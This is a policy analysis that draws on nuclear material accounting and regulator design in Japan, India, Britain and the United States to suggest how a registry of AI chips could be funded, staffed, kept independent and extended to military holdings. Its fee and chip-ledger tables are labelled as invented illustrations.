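Before 2013 Japan's science ministry (MEXT) promoted nuclear research and was also responsible for the country's nuclear material accounts. An older text of the Reactor Regulation Act, on the government website Japanese Law Translation, makes the science minister responsible for public notices on which materials fall under international control. According to ATOMICA (2013), an online nuclear encyclopedia, one division of the ministry's research and development bureau handled safeguards, while another handled fuel-cycle research and oversaw the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, the national nuclear laboratory. The accounts included the laboratory's own plutonium and uranium, so the same bureau was responsible both for the laboratory's success and for checking what it held.

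MEXT's *原子力規制委員会（原子力規制庁）への業務移管に伴う文部科学省の組織・所管業務の変更* (2013), a chart of the handover, shows the ministry's safeguards office moving to the NRA on April 1, 2013, and the NRA's annual report confirms the date. The accounts moved about six months after the new regulator opened.

The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *第２回 原子力委員会の在り方見直しのための有識者会議 ヒアリング資料* (2013), a briefing for a government review panel, lists the government's reasons as separating promotion from regulation and putting nuclear safety, physical security and safeguards in one agency. These reasons had little to do with accounting, and there had been no accounting scandal. The IAEA had concluded every year since 2003 that all of Japan's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. The science ministry had an obvious conflict of interest but, as far as outsiders could tell, still kept sound accounts.

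Japan's experience is evidence against assuming that a promotional body will falsify its records. But foreign inspectors were checking the science ministry's figures, and a compute registry would start without any, so Japan's case provides little evidence of what a promoter does when nobody outside government can check it.

The handover replaced the authority in charge of safeguards reporting, but most of the detailed work stayed with the same people and the same database. Since 1977 the Nuclear Material Control Center, a non-governmental foundation funded mostly by the government, has processed the accounts. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), an operator sends its report to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which forwards it to the center. The center checks the form, compares the figures with the operator's earlier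 reports and with those from other sites, and asks the operator to correct mistakes. It then converts the data into the IAEA's format and returns them to the NRA, which submits them through the foreign ministry.

The Nuclear Material Control Center has also carried out inspections since 1999. According to its brochure, it handles routine visits that leave no room for discretion, following written instructions from the NRA. Government inspectors do the less predictable work, such as checking a plant's design or accompanying the IAEA on visits to look for undeclared activity. A registry could divide its work similarly, with a contractor counting serial numbers in a data center and officials deciding which sites to visit and whether to accept an explanation for missing chips.

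Under the law's supplementary provisions, reports that operators had filed with the old bodies counted as filed with the new one, and overdue reports were now owed to the new one. Existing permits and regulations stayed in force. Without such clauses, a company could argue that its duty to report had ended with the old office, or that it need not file again until the new one had written its own rules. A compute registry statute should include these clauses from the start if the registry might move to another body.

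The ministries that previously handled regulation still have a role. METI supplies trade information for Japan's declarations to the IAEA, and both METI and the science ministry supply information on research that uses no nuclear material.

### What the transfer left unsettled

The stated purposes of Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center are partly promotional. Its brochure says that it contributes to the "healthy development" of the nuclear industry as well as to peaceful use, and the Nuclear Material Control Center (2025) lists a stable energy supply among its aims. These phrases may mean little in daily work. Still, Japan moved the accounts away from a promotional ministry but left the Center to process them. The Center's accountants remained contractors, although Japan had absorbed its safety experts into the regulator.

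Leaving the center alone kept experienced staff at work and avoided moving a large database during a reorganization. But it also means that the NRA depends on a single contractor, which would be hard to replace if its work deteriorated.

Neglect is also a risk, as it was in the American Atomic Energy Commission. The NRA's report for its first year in charge of the accounts devotes one of its 82 pages before the appendix to safeguards, though the NRA was cleaning up after a meltdown at the time. By 2021 commissioner Satoru Tanaka had the main responsibility for safeguards. World Nuclear News' *First reshuffle at Japanese regulator* had described his appointment as a break with the earlier approach to choosing commissioners, because of his past links to nuclear organizations. There is no sign that these links affected the accounts, and the IAEA's favorable conclusions continued after the handover.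 The transfer did no visible harm, but no published result shows that the accounts became more accurate.

The center's budget also gives a rough idea of what a national ledger costs. The center had 174 officers and staff in October 2024 and a budget of about 3.9 billion yen, or $26 million. At the end of 2017, Japan's accounts covered 116 nuclear facilities and 195 smaller locations, and the NRA collected simpler information from about 1,800 users of very small amounts. A compute registry might have a similar number of large sites, but it could well cost less because it would not need laboratories to analyze plutonium samples.

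### India's regulator without a statute

India set up its Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by government order. The board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chairman also ran the Department of Atomic Energy. The department developed reactors and controlled the state company that operated them, so the board reported to the head of the organization it was supposed to check. The government could also shrink the board's powers by order, and in 2000 it removed the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, the department's main laboratory, from the board's oversight.

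In 2012 India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, criticized the board's subordinate legal status and lack of power to make its own rules. The fines available were as low as 500 rupees, about $9 at the time. The auditor also found that only 5,270 of 57,443 medical X-ray facilities had registered and that the board had no detailed inventory of radiation sources. Two years earlier, a scrap dealer in Delhi had bought an old irradiator from a university without knowing that it contained radioactive cobalt, and one person died.

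The X-ray figures are the closest parallel in India's record to a failed compute registry. They are hard to blame on the Department of Atomic Energy's interest in promoting nuclear power, because the machines belonged to hospitals and clinics and the department had no obvious reason to hide them. The board had too few people and weak penalties. An independent keeper with the same staff and penalties would probably have missed most of the machines too.

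Parliament's Public Accounts Committee took up the audit in 2013 and, citing the Japanese investigation, warned of grave risks in having no independent regulator. The government had already introduced a bill for a new authority in September 2011, six months after Fukushima, but the bill lapsed when parliament dissolved in 2014. An IAEA review team recommended in 2015 that India put the board's independence into law, but India did not act on the recommendation for another decade.

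### What the SHANTI Act changed

In December 2025 India replaced its 1962 nuclear law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The act lets private companies build, own and operate nuclear plants, while the state keeps sensitive work such as enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel. It also gives the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board statutory status, so the government can no longer abolish it by order. An operator needs a license from the central government and a separate safety authorization from the board.

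Critics object mainly to the appointments. The government chooses the board's members on the advice of a selection committee that the Atomic Energy Commission sets up. The head of the Department of Atomic Energy can therefore still influence who regulates the department's reactors. Unlike Japan, India does not require parliament to consent to the appointments. A company that disputes one of the board's orders can take it to an advisory council, which the commission's chairman also leads.

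Statutory status does not guarantee the board an independent budget either, because its money has traditionally come through the Department of Atomic Energy. India's nuclear material accounts are less independent than its safety regulation, because a wing of the department itself has handled IAEA safeguards. Even a fully independent board would therefore not have made the accounts independent.

### Reform after an accident, or alongside a new market

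After Fukushima, Japanese politicians had the support they needed to take regulation away from METI, and they did it in about fifteen months. In India, where nobody had been evacuated, the accident led only to a failed bill. The department's position was as strong as before, and a damning audit did not weaken it. The Indian government acted when it wanted private investment, because companies and their lenders would be wary of a regulator that answered to the owner of competing reactors.

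The circumstances in which each country legislated affected the regulator's design. Japan legislated while the public was angry with the promoters, and it gave the NRA strong protections. The accounts moved along with everything else, although nobody had complained about them. India legislated to attract an industry, and the promoters kept their influence over appointments. Two countries are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is consistent with the balance of power when each country legislated.

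Supporters of an independent compute registry probably cannot wait for a disaster like Fukushima, because missing chips cause no meltdown and the anger that helped Japan's reformers might never come. A government courting data center investors is in a position more like India's. It can make reporting a condition of land, grid connections or tax relief, and companies that want these will probably accept it. But its industry ministry will also be at its most influential then, and is likely to ask to run the registry.

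If that ministry has to start the registry, the statute could set a date for transferring it to an independent keeper and specify who will appoint the keeper's leaders. A separate technical office should run the database from the beginning, so that the ministry has less to hand over and less excuse for delay.

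## How Britain pays for and staffs its nuclear regulator

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gets more than nine-tenths of its income by charging the industry it inspects. Japan's nuclear regulator depends on government money, and India's has traditionally received its budget through the department whose reactors it checks. Charging the industry spares ONR most annual budget fights but leaves it dependent on a few large payers. A compute registry funded this way would probably be just as dependent, because a handful of companies own most AI chips.

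### One body for safety, security and the accounts

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used to be part of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Under the Energy Act 2013, it became a separate public corporation in April 2014. It regulates nuclear safety, security at civil nuclear sites and the transport of radioactive material.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also keeps the national accounts of nuclear material. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear community, did this until the end of 2020. British operators sent their reports to the European Commission, whose inspectors checked them and reported to the IAEA. When Britain left Euratom, it needed its own accounting system and gave the job to ONR. ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* describes the role as regulating British operators and making sure that the country meets its international obligations.

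Taxpayers paid to set up the new system. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) lists £7.4 million of income under the heading "Euratom" in 2021–22 and none afterwards. New fee regulations took effect in April 2022, and operators began paying most of the running costs. A compute registry could be funded the same way, with public money for the database and fees once there are entries to maintain.

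Safeguards, the work that includes the accounts, cost £7.3 million in 2025–26, about 7 percent of the cost of all the work for which ONR charges fees. Licensing nuclear sites cost £58 million. With so large a gap, ONR might neglect safeguards, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Separate safeguards fees help a little, because ONR cannot simply spend them on reactors. But its managers could still move safeguards inspectors to reactor work, where they would bill their hours to reactor operators. ONR says it met all its safeguards obligations in 2025–26 and sent its reports to the IAEA on time.

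### A change of sponsor

Every British public body of this kind has a sponsoring ministry, which oversees its finances and answers for it in Parliament. For twelve years the sponsor of the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) was the Department for Work and Pensions, which has no responsibility for nuclear policy. On August 1, 2026, sponsorship passed to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, which wants more nuclear power stations. ONR's *New administrative sponsorship change for ONR* (2026) describes the change as administrative and says it does not affect ONR's legal powers or how it regulates.

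That is true of the statute, but a sponsor has other ways to influence a regulator. ONR's board appoints the chief executive, but a minister must approve the appointment and agree the pay. ONR owed its old sponsor £7.7 million in loans at the end of March 2026, including a £2 million loan that it must start to repay if its sponsor changes. The ministries were still discussing the terms when ONR signed its accounts. Britain has moved ONR's sponsorship toward a ministry that promotes nuclear power, the kind of ministry from which Japan removed its regulator.

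The government also plans to give ONR a statutory objective to further the country's growth, climate and national security goals, according to a UK government policy paper. This follows a 2025 review of nuclear regulation that made 47 recommendations, to which the government responded with a plan to speed up new projects. ONR will by default lead the other regulators on nuclear fission projects, and a new Commission on Nuclear Regulation will follow, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) reports that by September ONR had told ministers how it would speed up licensing.

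Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that these reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down safety risks. A growth objective is unlikely to make plutonium accounting less accurate. But if the keeper of a compute registry had a growth objective, operators could cite it to oppose further inspections or a lower reporting threshold.

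### Who pays, and for what

ONR spent £105.7 million in 2025–26, against a budget of £112.3 million. Its income was £105.5 million, of which the nuclear industry paid £98.5 million, or 93 percent. Another £4.6 million came from grants, and the government paid most of the rest for particular jobs, such as work on new reactor technologies.

ONR's staff record the hours they spend on each piece of work, and ONR uses these records to bill the operators for its full costs. The bill includes overheads and a charge of 3.5 percent on ONR's net assets. Ministers make the fee regulations, and the sponsoring minister approves the overall framework for ONR's resources. Within those limits, ONR's board sets the yearly budget. ONR does not aim for a profit, and in 2025–26 its fees fell £161,000 short of the work's £99.6 million cost.

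Most of the main grant pays for activities that ONR may not charge to industry, such as fire safety. ONR cannot use fees to pay for prosecutions either, so it gets a separate grant for them, which was £245,000 in 2025–26. Billing an operator for the case against it before a court had ruled would be awkward. But with the change of sponsor, the ministry that promotes nuclear power will probably control the money for prosecuting nuclear companies. A registry statute should let the keeper pay for enforcement from its general income, so that neither an operator nor a minister can stop a case by withholding money for it.

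### American fees go through Congress

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also charges its licensees. A 2019 law, the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act, requires it to recover approximately its whole budget through fees, excluding activities such as some homeland security work and writing rules for advanced reactors. With these exclusions, fees covered roughly 85 percent of the budget in the 2025 fiscal year, a somewhat smaller share than in Britain.

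The NRC charges a little over $300 an hour for reviews and inspections and recovers most of its remaining costs through annual fees on license holders. The 2019 law caps the annual fee for an operating reactor. Since October 2025, companies applying to build advanced reactors have paid less than half the normal hourly rate, because Congress wanted to encourage them.

Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend, so the funding lapse of October 2025 interrupted its work even though its licensees were liable for most of its costs. Companies complain about the NRC's bills, which is the main drawback of fee funding, yet the fees give it little protection from budget politics. ONR collects its charges directly and can spend them without a yearly vote in Parliament.

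### Staff and pay

ONR had an average of 658 full-time-equivalent staff in 2025–26, ten fewer than the year before, and staff costs made up 72 percent of its spending. Median pay was £87,184, more than twice the national median for full-time work, and a quarter of staff received more than about £108,000. ONR still has special payments to keep people with rare skills, which suggests that its ordinary salaries do not always match industry pay. It trains apprentices in nuclear engineering to bring in younger people, but still reports a skills shortage across the sector.

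Turnover was 6.1 percent, or about 40 people, mainly through retirement and resignation. ONR says the departures caused no concern about capacity. The risk of regulatory capture depends on where those people went. It would be worrying if ten experienced inspectors had joined one operator, even though forty retirements would be harmless. A registry keeper should publish how many of its former staff join each company it regulates.

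Despite a steady income and good salaries, ONR had more trouble with its senior management. Its chief executive retired, his successor took over in July 2025, and a finance director resigned after less than a year. The government's internal auditors gave only "limited" assurance about ONR's governance, risk management and controls, citing unstable leadership and gaps in capability. The National Audit Office, which audits the accounts for Parliament, found nothing wrong with the financial statements.

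A registry keeper would have a harder time hiring engineers than ONR does. Leading AI and chip companies can pay experienced engineers several times ONR's median pay, partly in shares, and no public body is likely to match that. But much of the keeper's work is closer to auditing, and needs people who can reconcile sales records, run a secure database and check serial numbers in data centres. The keeper might need only twenty or thirty chip engineers, to decide which new products count and to spot implausible explanations. It could pay them well from fee income, provided the statute exempts them from ordinary civil service pay scales. American proposals for AI offices include special pay rules for the same reason.

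### When fees lead to capture

The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former US banking regulator, shows the risk of funding a regulator through fees. It depended on fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank could often change regulators by changing its type of charter. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to it in 2007. In 2011 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that one bank, Washington Mutual, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. The agency's examiners had found more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual over five years, but the agency did little to make the bank fix them. The bank failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency two years later.

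Fees do not explain all of this, since regulators with other sources of income also missed the mortgage crisis. The fees were dangerous because a bank could switch to another regulator and pay them there instead.

Companies can also gain influence when they negotiate what their fees will buy. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reviews under agreements that include deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the finding, and even if it is correct, the deadlines may have caused the problems regardless of who paid. It would still be unwise to let chip owners negotiate how quickly a registry keeper must close an investigation.

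By these standards ONR looks vulnerable in one respect, because two customers provided 56 percent of its fee revenue in 2025–26. They paid £33.5 million and £22.4 million. ONR does not name them, though one is probably Sellafield, the huge state-owned site where Britain stores and treats nuclear waste. But British nuclear sites must pay ONR's fees and cannot choose another regulator. ONR also shows little sign of going easy on large sites. In 2025–26 it kept several Sellafield facilities at its highest level of regulatory attention and moved the Hartlepool power station up to that level.

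Hourly billing may encourage a regulator to inspect more than necessary, since more inspection brings in more money. ONR cannot keep a profit, so the temptation is weak, but its managers could still use extra work to justify keeping staff. Companies have a fair complaint if nobody outside the regulator checks whether the hours were necessary.

Fees can also protect a regulator's budget. Industry payments to ONR rose from £74.8 million in 2021–22 to £98.5 million in 2025–26, partly because operators took over the cost of safeguards. Over those years ONR did not have to compete with schools and hospitals for most of its budget. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which Convergence Analysis judged severely underfunded, has to ask Congress for its money. A registry would probably struggle to compete for government funding, because few voters would notice if it inspected half as many sites.

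### An illustrative registry with five large payers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem. Suppose a registry costs $60 million a year, about six times what ONR spends on safeguards, and charges operators in proportion to their registered computing capacity. Five companies hold 70 percent of that capacity, so together they pay $42 million. With equal shares, each would pay $8.4 million, but the table assumes an uneven split. Its last column shows the charges if company A refuses to pay and the keeper spreads the loss among everyone else.

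| Operator | Share of capacity | Normal charge | Charge if A refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | $15.0 million | $0 |
| B | 18% | $10.8 million | $14.4 million |
| C | 12% | $7.2 million | $9.6 million |
| D | 9% | $5.4 million | $7.2 million |
| E | 6% | $3.6 million | $4.8 million |
| All others | 30% | $18.0 million | $24.0 million |
| Total | 100% | $60.0 million | $60.0 million |

If A refuses to pay, the keeper loses three months' income. If it passes the loss on, every other bill rises by a third, and B has a good reason to stop paying too. If it absorbs the loss, it has to cut inspections, possibly including A's.

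With 10 million H100-equivalents on the registry, the charge would be $6 a year for each, while a single advanced chip may cost $40,000. No large company would refuse to pay just to save that money, but one might refuse during a dispute over an inspection, because $15 million matters far more to the keeper than to A.

A compulsory levy would deal with part of this. The statute would make an unpaid charge a legal debt, add interest and require companies to pay before disputing a charge. A would presumably lose in court, but if the case took eighteen months, the keeper would have to manage without $22.5 million until it ended.

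A reserve could cover that period. A 5 percent surcharge on everyone's bill would raise $3 million a year, so the keeper would need seven and a half years to save $22.5 million. The reserve would be too small for most of that time unless the government filled it at the start. ONR has much less in reserve. The £7.8 million in cash it held at the end of March 2026 would replace its largest customer's payments for about twelve weeks.

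The third remedy is to have companies pay the treasury, which gives the keeper $60 million whether or not everyone has paid. A's refusal would cost the keeper nothing, and A would face a tax collector with plenty of other income. The danger would come from the government instead, because a 25 percent budget cut would remove as much money as A's refusal would have. A permanent appropriation would reduce that danger in the United States. Congress funds the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in a similar way, outside the yearly budget, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 2024. But in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

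The best arrangement is probably a compulsory levy paid to the treasury, a standing appropriation and a reserve of $15 million. The reserve would cover three months, which is longer than the 43-day government shutdown of 2025. The law would have to let the keeper spend the reserve without a new vote.

Charging by capacity also gives companies a small reason to underreport. If A hid a fifth of its chips, its bill would fall by about $2.4 million and its competitors would pay the difference. They could not object because they could not see A's entry. A flat charge for each site would remove this incentive but would be unfair to small operators. The saving is small compared with the value of the chips, so inspections and penalties should be enough to deal with underreporting.

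### Britain prepares to register data centers

Britain is about to require many data centers to register with a regulator, though for cyber security. The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would class data centers as essential services, alongside energy and water. The House of Commons finished its first consideration of the bill in June 2026, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). In late November it considered the House of Lords' changes. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the Lords will take up the bill again on December 7, so it is close to becoming law. The law firm Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres* explains that the data center rules would start later, through secondary legislation.

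The bill covers data centers whose computing equipment can draw at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site solely for its own business. A UK government policy paper says operators of these data centers will have to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, and give it certain information.

Operators must also report serious incidents within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. Business Quarter notes that this requirement covers significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service. On October 19, the government proposed an amendment that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

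Ofcom would get most of the five powers a registry keeper needs. The bill builds on 2018 regulations that let a regulator demand information and send inspectors into business premises at a reasonable time without a warrant. The maximum fine for a serious breach would be £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ofcom could recover its costs through regular charges, after consulting the companies that would pay them. Ministers would keep the power to change the thresholds.

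However, this would have large gaps as a compute registry. The thresholds do not distinguish between a megawatt that runs roughly 700 H100s and one that runs ordinary web servers. A developer that trained models only for its own use could run about 7,000 H100s just below the 10-megawatt limit and stay off the register. At the efficiency assumed earlier, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in just over four days. Ofcom would need a separate threshold for AI hardware and the authority to ask how many chips of each type a site holds.

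The original plan made the technology ministry and Ofcom joint regulators of data centers, with Ofcom doing the daily work. The ministry also promoted AI and looked for sites for new data centers. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the ministry. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, while telecoms went to an enlarged culture and digital ministry. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's September 2026 *DCMS cyber security newsletter* carries the culture ministry's name, so that ministry has probably taken over cyber security and the government's share of data center regulation.

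Britain may therefore have separated AI promotion from data center oversight by accident. The prime minister wanted to reorganize economic policy, and a successor could put the two jobs back in one ministry just as quickly. Ofcom is better protected because it is a statutory body with its own board and recovers much of its cost from the companies it regulates. If Britain wants a compute registry, it could make Ofcom solely responsible for the entries and inspections, and let ministers set the thresholds in regulations that Parliament can reject.

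## The American nuclear ledger and the military's share of it

Britain's nuclear regulator requires reports from operators and keeps the accounts, while the United States divides those jobs between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders civilian companies to report their nuclear material, but the database that records it belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that makes nuclear weapons. The database covers civilian sites and weapons laboratories in detail, but has little more than summary accounts for the armed forces. A compute registry would face the same limit, because armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips.

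### Who runs the ledger

The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) grew out of government bookkeeping. At first the government owned all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium and lent it to scientists and companies. According to the NRC's *Material Control and Accounting*, the Atomic Energy Commission had a financial duty to track these loans. NMMSS still holds records from the 1940s.

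A division of the NNSA now manages the system, the Department of Energy and the NRC share the cost, and a contractor does the daily work. *Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree of the contractor's staff, reports that the system handles more than half a million records a year. Software catches formatting errors, and analysts check the rest by hand and contact the site about anything odd. They also periodically compare each site's books with its physical inventory. Some government sites still file electronic versions of the old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype.

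These checks do not catch everything. In 2009 the Department of Energy's inspector general looked at 40 civilian facilities that held government-owned material and found that the department could not accurately account for some of the material at 15 of them.

The Department of Energy's order *Integration of Nuclear Material & Strategic Planning* (2026) makes NMMSS the official national accounting system and describes it as classified. A compute registry that recorded military and civilian chips in one database would probably have to be classified too. Inspectors would then need security clearances to read it, unless the keeper could extract an unclassified civilian part.

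### How civilian companies report

The civilian rules, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*, require a licensed company to report if it holds even one gram of plutonium or of the uranium isotopes that can fuel a bomb. A company that ships a gram or more must file a report by the end of the next working day, and the receiver must file its own within ten days of delivery. Analysts can then match the two reports.

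Each company also files a balance report and a list from its physical inventory. Most do this once a year, and the few with large amounts of weapons-usable material do it every six months. A company has 30 days to resolve a discrepancy that the NRC points out, and it must report a theft or loss within one hour of discovering it.

The companies send their routine reports to the NNSA's database, but their duty to file comes mostly from the NRC. According to older NRC instructions, the agency that requires the data also monitors compliance. An NNSA analyst who spots a mistake in a commercial company's figures can ask for a correction, and the NRC can require one.

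A compute registry could divide the work the same way. The Commerce Department could hold the database while an independent body wrote the reporting rules and punished violations. But that body would need direct access to the database, because otherwise a department that wanted to protect a company could delay reporting a discrepancy. The NRC is in a fairly strong position on access because it sponsors the nuclear ledger and pays part of its cost.

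### How the weapons sites report

The NRC's rules do not apply at the weapons plants and laboratories. Contractors run most of these sites, and the Department of Energy puts its accounting requirements into their contracts. On August 5, 2026, the department approved an order, *Safeguards and Security Program*, that replaced eight earlier ones. Existing contracts keep the old requirements until the department amends them.

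The new order uses the same basic method as the civilian rules, and contractors also report to NMMSS. But a federal official designated for the site approves the accounting plan and decides how often the contractor must count its material. The order's stated purpose includes removing "unnecessary burdens, delays, and expenses" that hinder the department's national security work. Some of the old requirements may well have been wasteful, but the department decides how much counting is enough while also being responsible for delivering warheads on time.

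The ledger becomes much less detailed once the armed forces take the material. NNSA's *Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS) Users Guide* (2022) lists one receiver code each for the Air Force, Army and Navy, one for training material and one for the Defense Department as a whole. The Army's single code doesn't show which base received the material. Department of Energy offices keep "memorandum" accounts of what the armed forces have received. The 2026 order on nuclear materials also excludes the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, where it manages Department of Energy material at other sites.

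For transfers outside the weapons stockpile, the shipper fills in the standard form and the receiver signs for the material. But the armed forces have no prescribed shipping form for returning material that is neither from the stockpile nor used for training, and the site that takes it back records the quantity "if available".

### Where civilian authority stops

Foreign inspectors see even less of the American military's holdings. The United States was not obliged to accept inspections, because it already had nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It accepted them voluntarily to show other countries that inspections would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Its agreement with the IAEA, as the NRC quotes it, lets the agency inspect American facilities except those associated with "activities with direct national security significance".

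The US government decides which facilities fit that description and gives the IAEA a list, which it can change as it sees fit. In 2020, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards*, the list had close to 300 facilities. The IAEA was inspecting one of them, a storage vault at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, and collecting accounting reports from four others. Rubenstone and colleagues later give the same totals. The agency's limited interest in American civilian plants makes sense, because a country with thousands of warheads has little reason to divert reactor fuel. But another party to an agreement on AI chips might want to check the American military's holdings in particular.

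Domestic regulation makes the same exception. When Congress created the NRC, it left defense nuclear facilities out of the agency's remit, as the NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains. The Secretary of Energy is therefore both "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites, a phrase from the law that Sosson (2026), a department official, quotes in *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*.

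Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because of concerns about safety at these sites. The board has five seats and keeps inspectors at five sites. It does not audit the material accounts, and its remit excludes naval reactors and the transport of nuclear explosives. But it is the closest the weapons sites come to having a permanent civilian inspector, so its recent troubles show what could go wrong for a registry keeper.

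The board can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and make formal recommendations, but it cannot order a site to do anything. According to the DNFSB's *Board Tools*, the Secretary must accept or reject each recommendation on the public record.

Even this modest power depends on the board having enough members. By August 2025 it had two, one short of a quorum, according to the GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). One of them left in October. The Spokesman-Review reported that if nobody filled the seats, the board would lose its power to issue formal recommendations in January 2026, after a year without a quorum. In July 2026 Patricia Lee was still its only member.

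That month Lee told Congress that the Department of Energy had explicitly denied eight requests for access in the first half of the year. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026) reports that some of these decisions took away access the board's staff had had for years. The reviews the board could not do included one of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. These testers help protect nuclear explosives from stray current. *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reports that the material the board lacks in Nevada includes schedules of highly hazardous work and operational databases.

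The law already entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access", but this has not been enough, and a subpoena would set one part of the executive branch against another. A civilian registry keeper with the same wording in its statute should expect similar treatment from a defense department that did not want it there. The statute would have to give refusal a consequence that did not depend on the department's cooperation.

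### Britain lets a civilian regulator in

Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has more power over weapons sites than the American safety board does. It licenses Aldermaston and Burghfield, the two main sites of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes and maintains British warheads. ONR's inspectors have the necessary clearances and can give binding orders, whereas the American board can only make recommendations. In 2012 ONR's inspectors served a formal notice on the establishment over corroded steelwork in a building at Aldermaston.

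The Ministry of Defence's own nuclear safety regulator, not ONR, oversees the design of the weapons. It also covers submarine reactors. The naval base where Britain keeps its missile submarines does not need a license from ONR, because the ministry runs it directly. A civilian inspector can therefore check whether a building is safe for handling plutonium without judging the warhead inside it. The same approach could work for chips, because an inspector can read serial numbers from a rack without learning what the chips are computing.

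The nuclear accounts are less open. ONR's safeguards work covers civilian material, and Britain's agreement with the IAEA lets the government withdraw material for national security reasons. But in 1998 the government promised to limit future withdrawals to small quantities unsuitable for nuclear explosives, and to publish the details. A registry could likewise publish how many chips move from civilian to military accounts each year. That would reveal little about any one site but make a sudden transfer of 200,000 chips hard to hide.

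### Military chips and the law

Governments disclose some of their military computing. The NNSA's supercomputer El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips that can also train AI models. The laboratory published El Capitan's speed before moving the machine to classified weapons work. The intelligence agencies disclose much less, and other organizations own much of the computing they use.

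Amazon has run a cloud region for top-secret work since 2014, and Microsoft, Google and Oracle also sell classified computing. In November 2025 Amazon announced plans to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of computing for federal customers across its top-secret, secret and unclassified government regions. At roughly 700 H100s per megawatt, that would be enough for about 900,000 H100s. Amazon would own the chips, but an intelligence agency might be using some of them, and a civilian agency could be using others in the same region.

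Cloud companies usually isolate their top-secret regions, but a smaller contractor may use a secure room in an ordinary data center. A registry inspector would count the racks outside that room but would not enter it. The contractor could move a rack into the room over a weekend, and unless it had to report the move, the chips would disappear from the civilian count without any sale or shipment.

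Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act already excludes AI systems that any organization, including a private contractor, uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The act still covers systems that also have civilian uses. It regulates AI systems and models, so it would not by itself exempt chips from a registry. The EU's rule on data center energy reports is a closer precedent, and it exempts data centers that provide their services exclusively for defense and civil protection.

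An American registry law could exempt the Pentagon without mentioning it. Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government, and the Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in 2019. A bill that required every "person" with a large cluster to report would probably miss clusters the Defense Department owns. The bill would still cover Amazon, including its classified cloud regions, unless Congress exempted contractors. The Chip Security Act would not help because it concerns exported chips.

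Congress should settle both questions in the statute. The simplest rule would require owners to report every chip, wherever it is, and let a federal customer ask the keeper not to publish the location and the user. The keeper would then know how many chips Amazon had without publishing which of them the CIA used.

### A ledger with one unchecked line

Suppose manufacturers have supplied 10 million chips to a country, after subtracting exports and scrapped chips. Civilian owners declare 8.9 million. The defense ministry reports 0.9 million as a single figure, with no sites or serial numbers. The sum is the one nuclear accountants use:

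unexplained chips = chips supplied − civilian declarations − defense figure

This leaves 0.2 million chips unexplained. The first column of numbers below assumes the defense figure is correct. In the second, the ministry raises its figure until the books balance. In the third, the ministry has overstated its holdings by 0.1 million from the start, perhaps because it counted chips it had ordered but not yet received.

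| Millions of chips | Correct defense figure | Figure raised to close the gap | Figure overstated from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Declared by civilian owners | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Reported by defense ministry | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Unexplained on paper | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Really held by the military | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Really missing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The registry keeper cannot tell which column describes its situation. It knows only that 1.1 million chips are absent from the civilian declarations. Even two percent of the national total, or 200,000 H100s, would cost $8 billion at $40,000 each. At 40 percent of peak speed, those chips would perform 10^24 operations in about three and a half hours.

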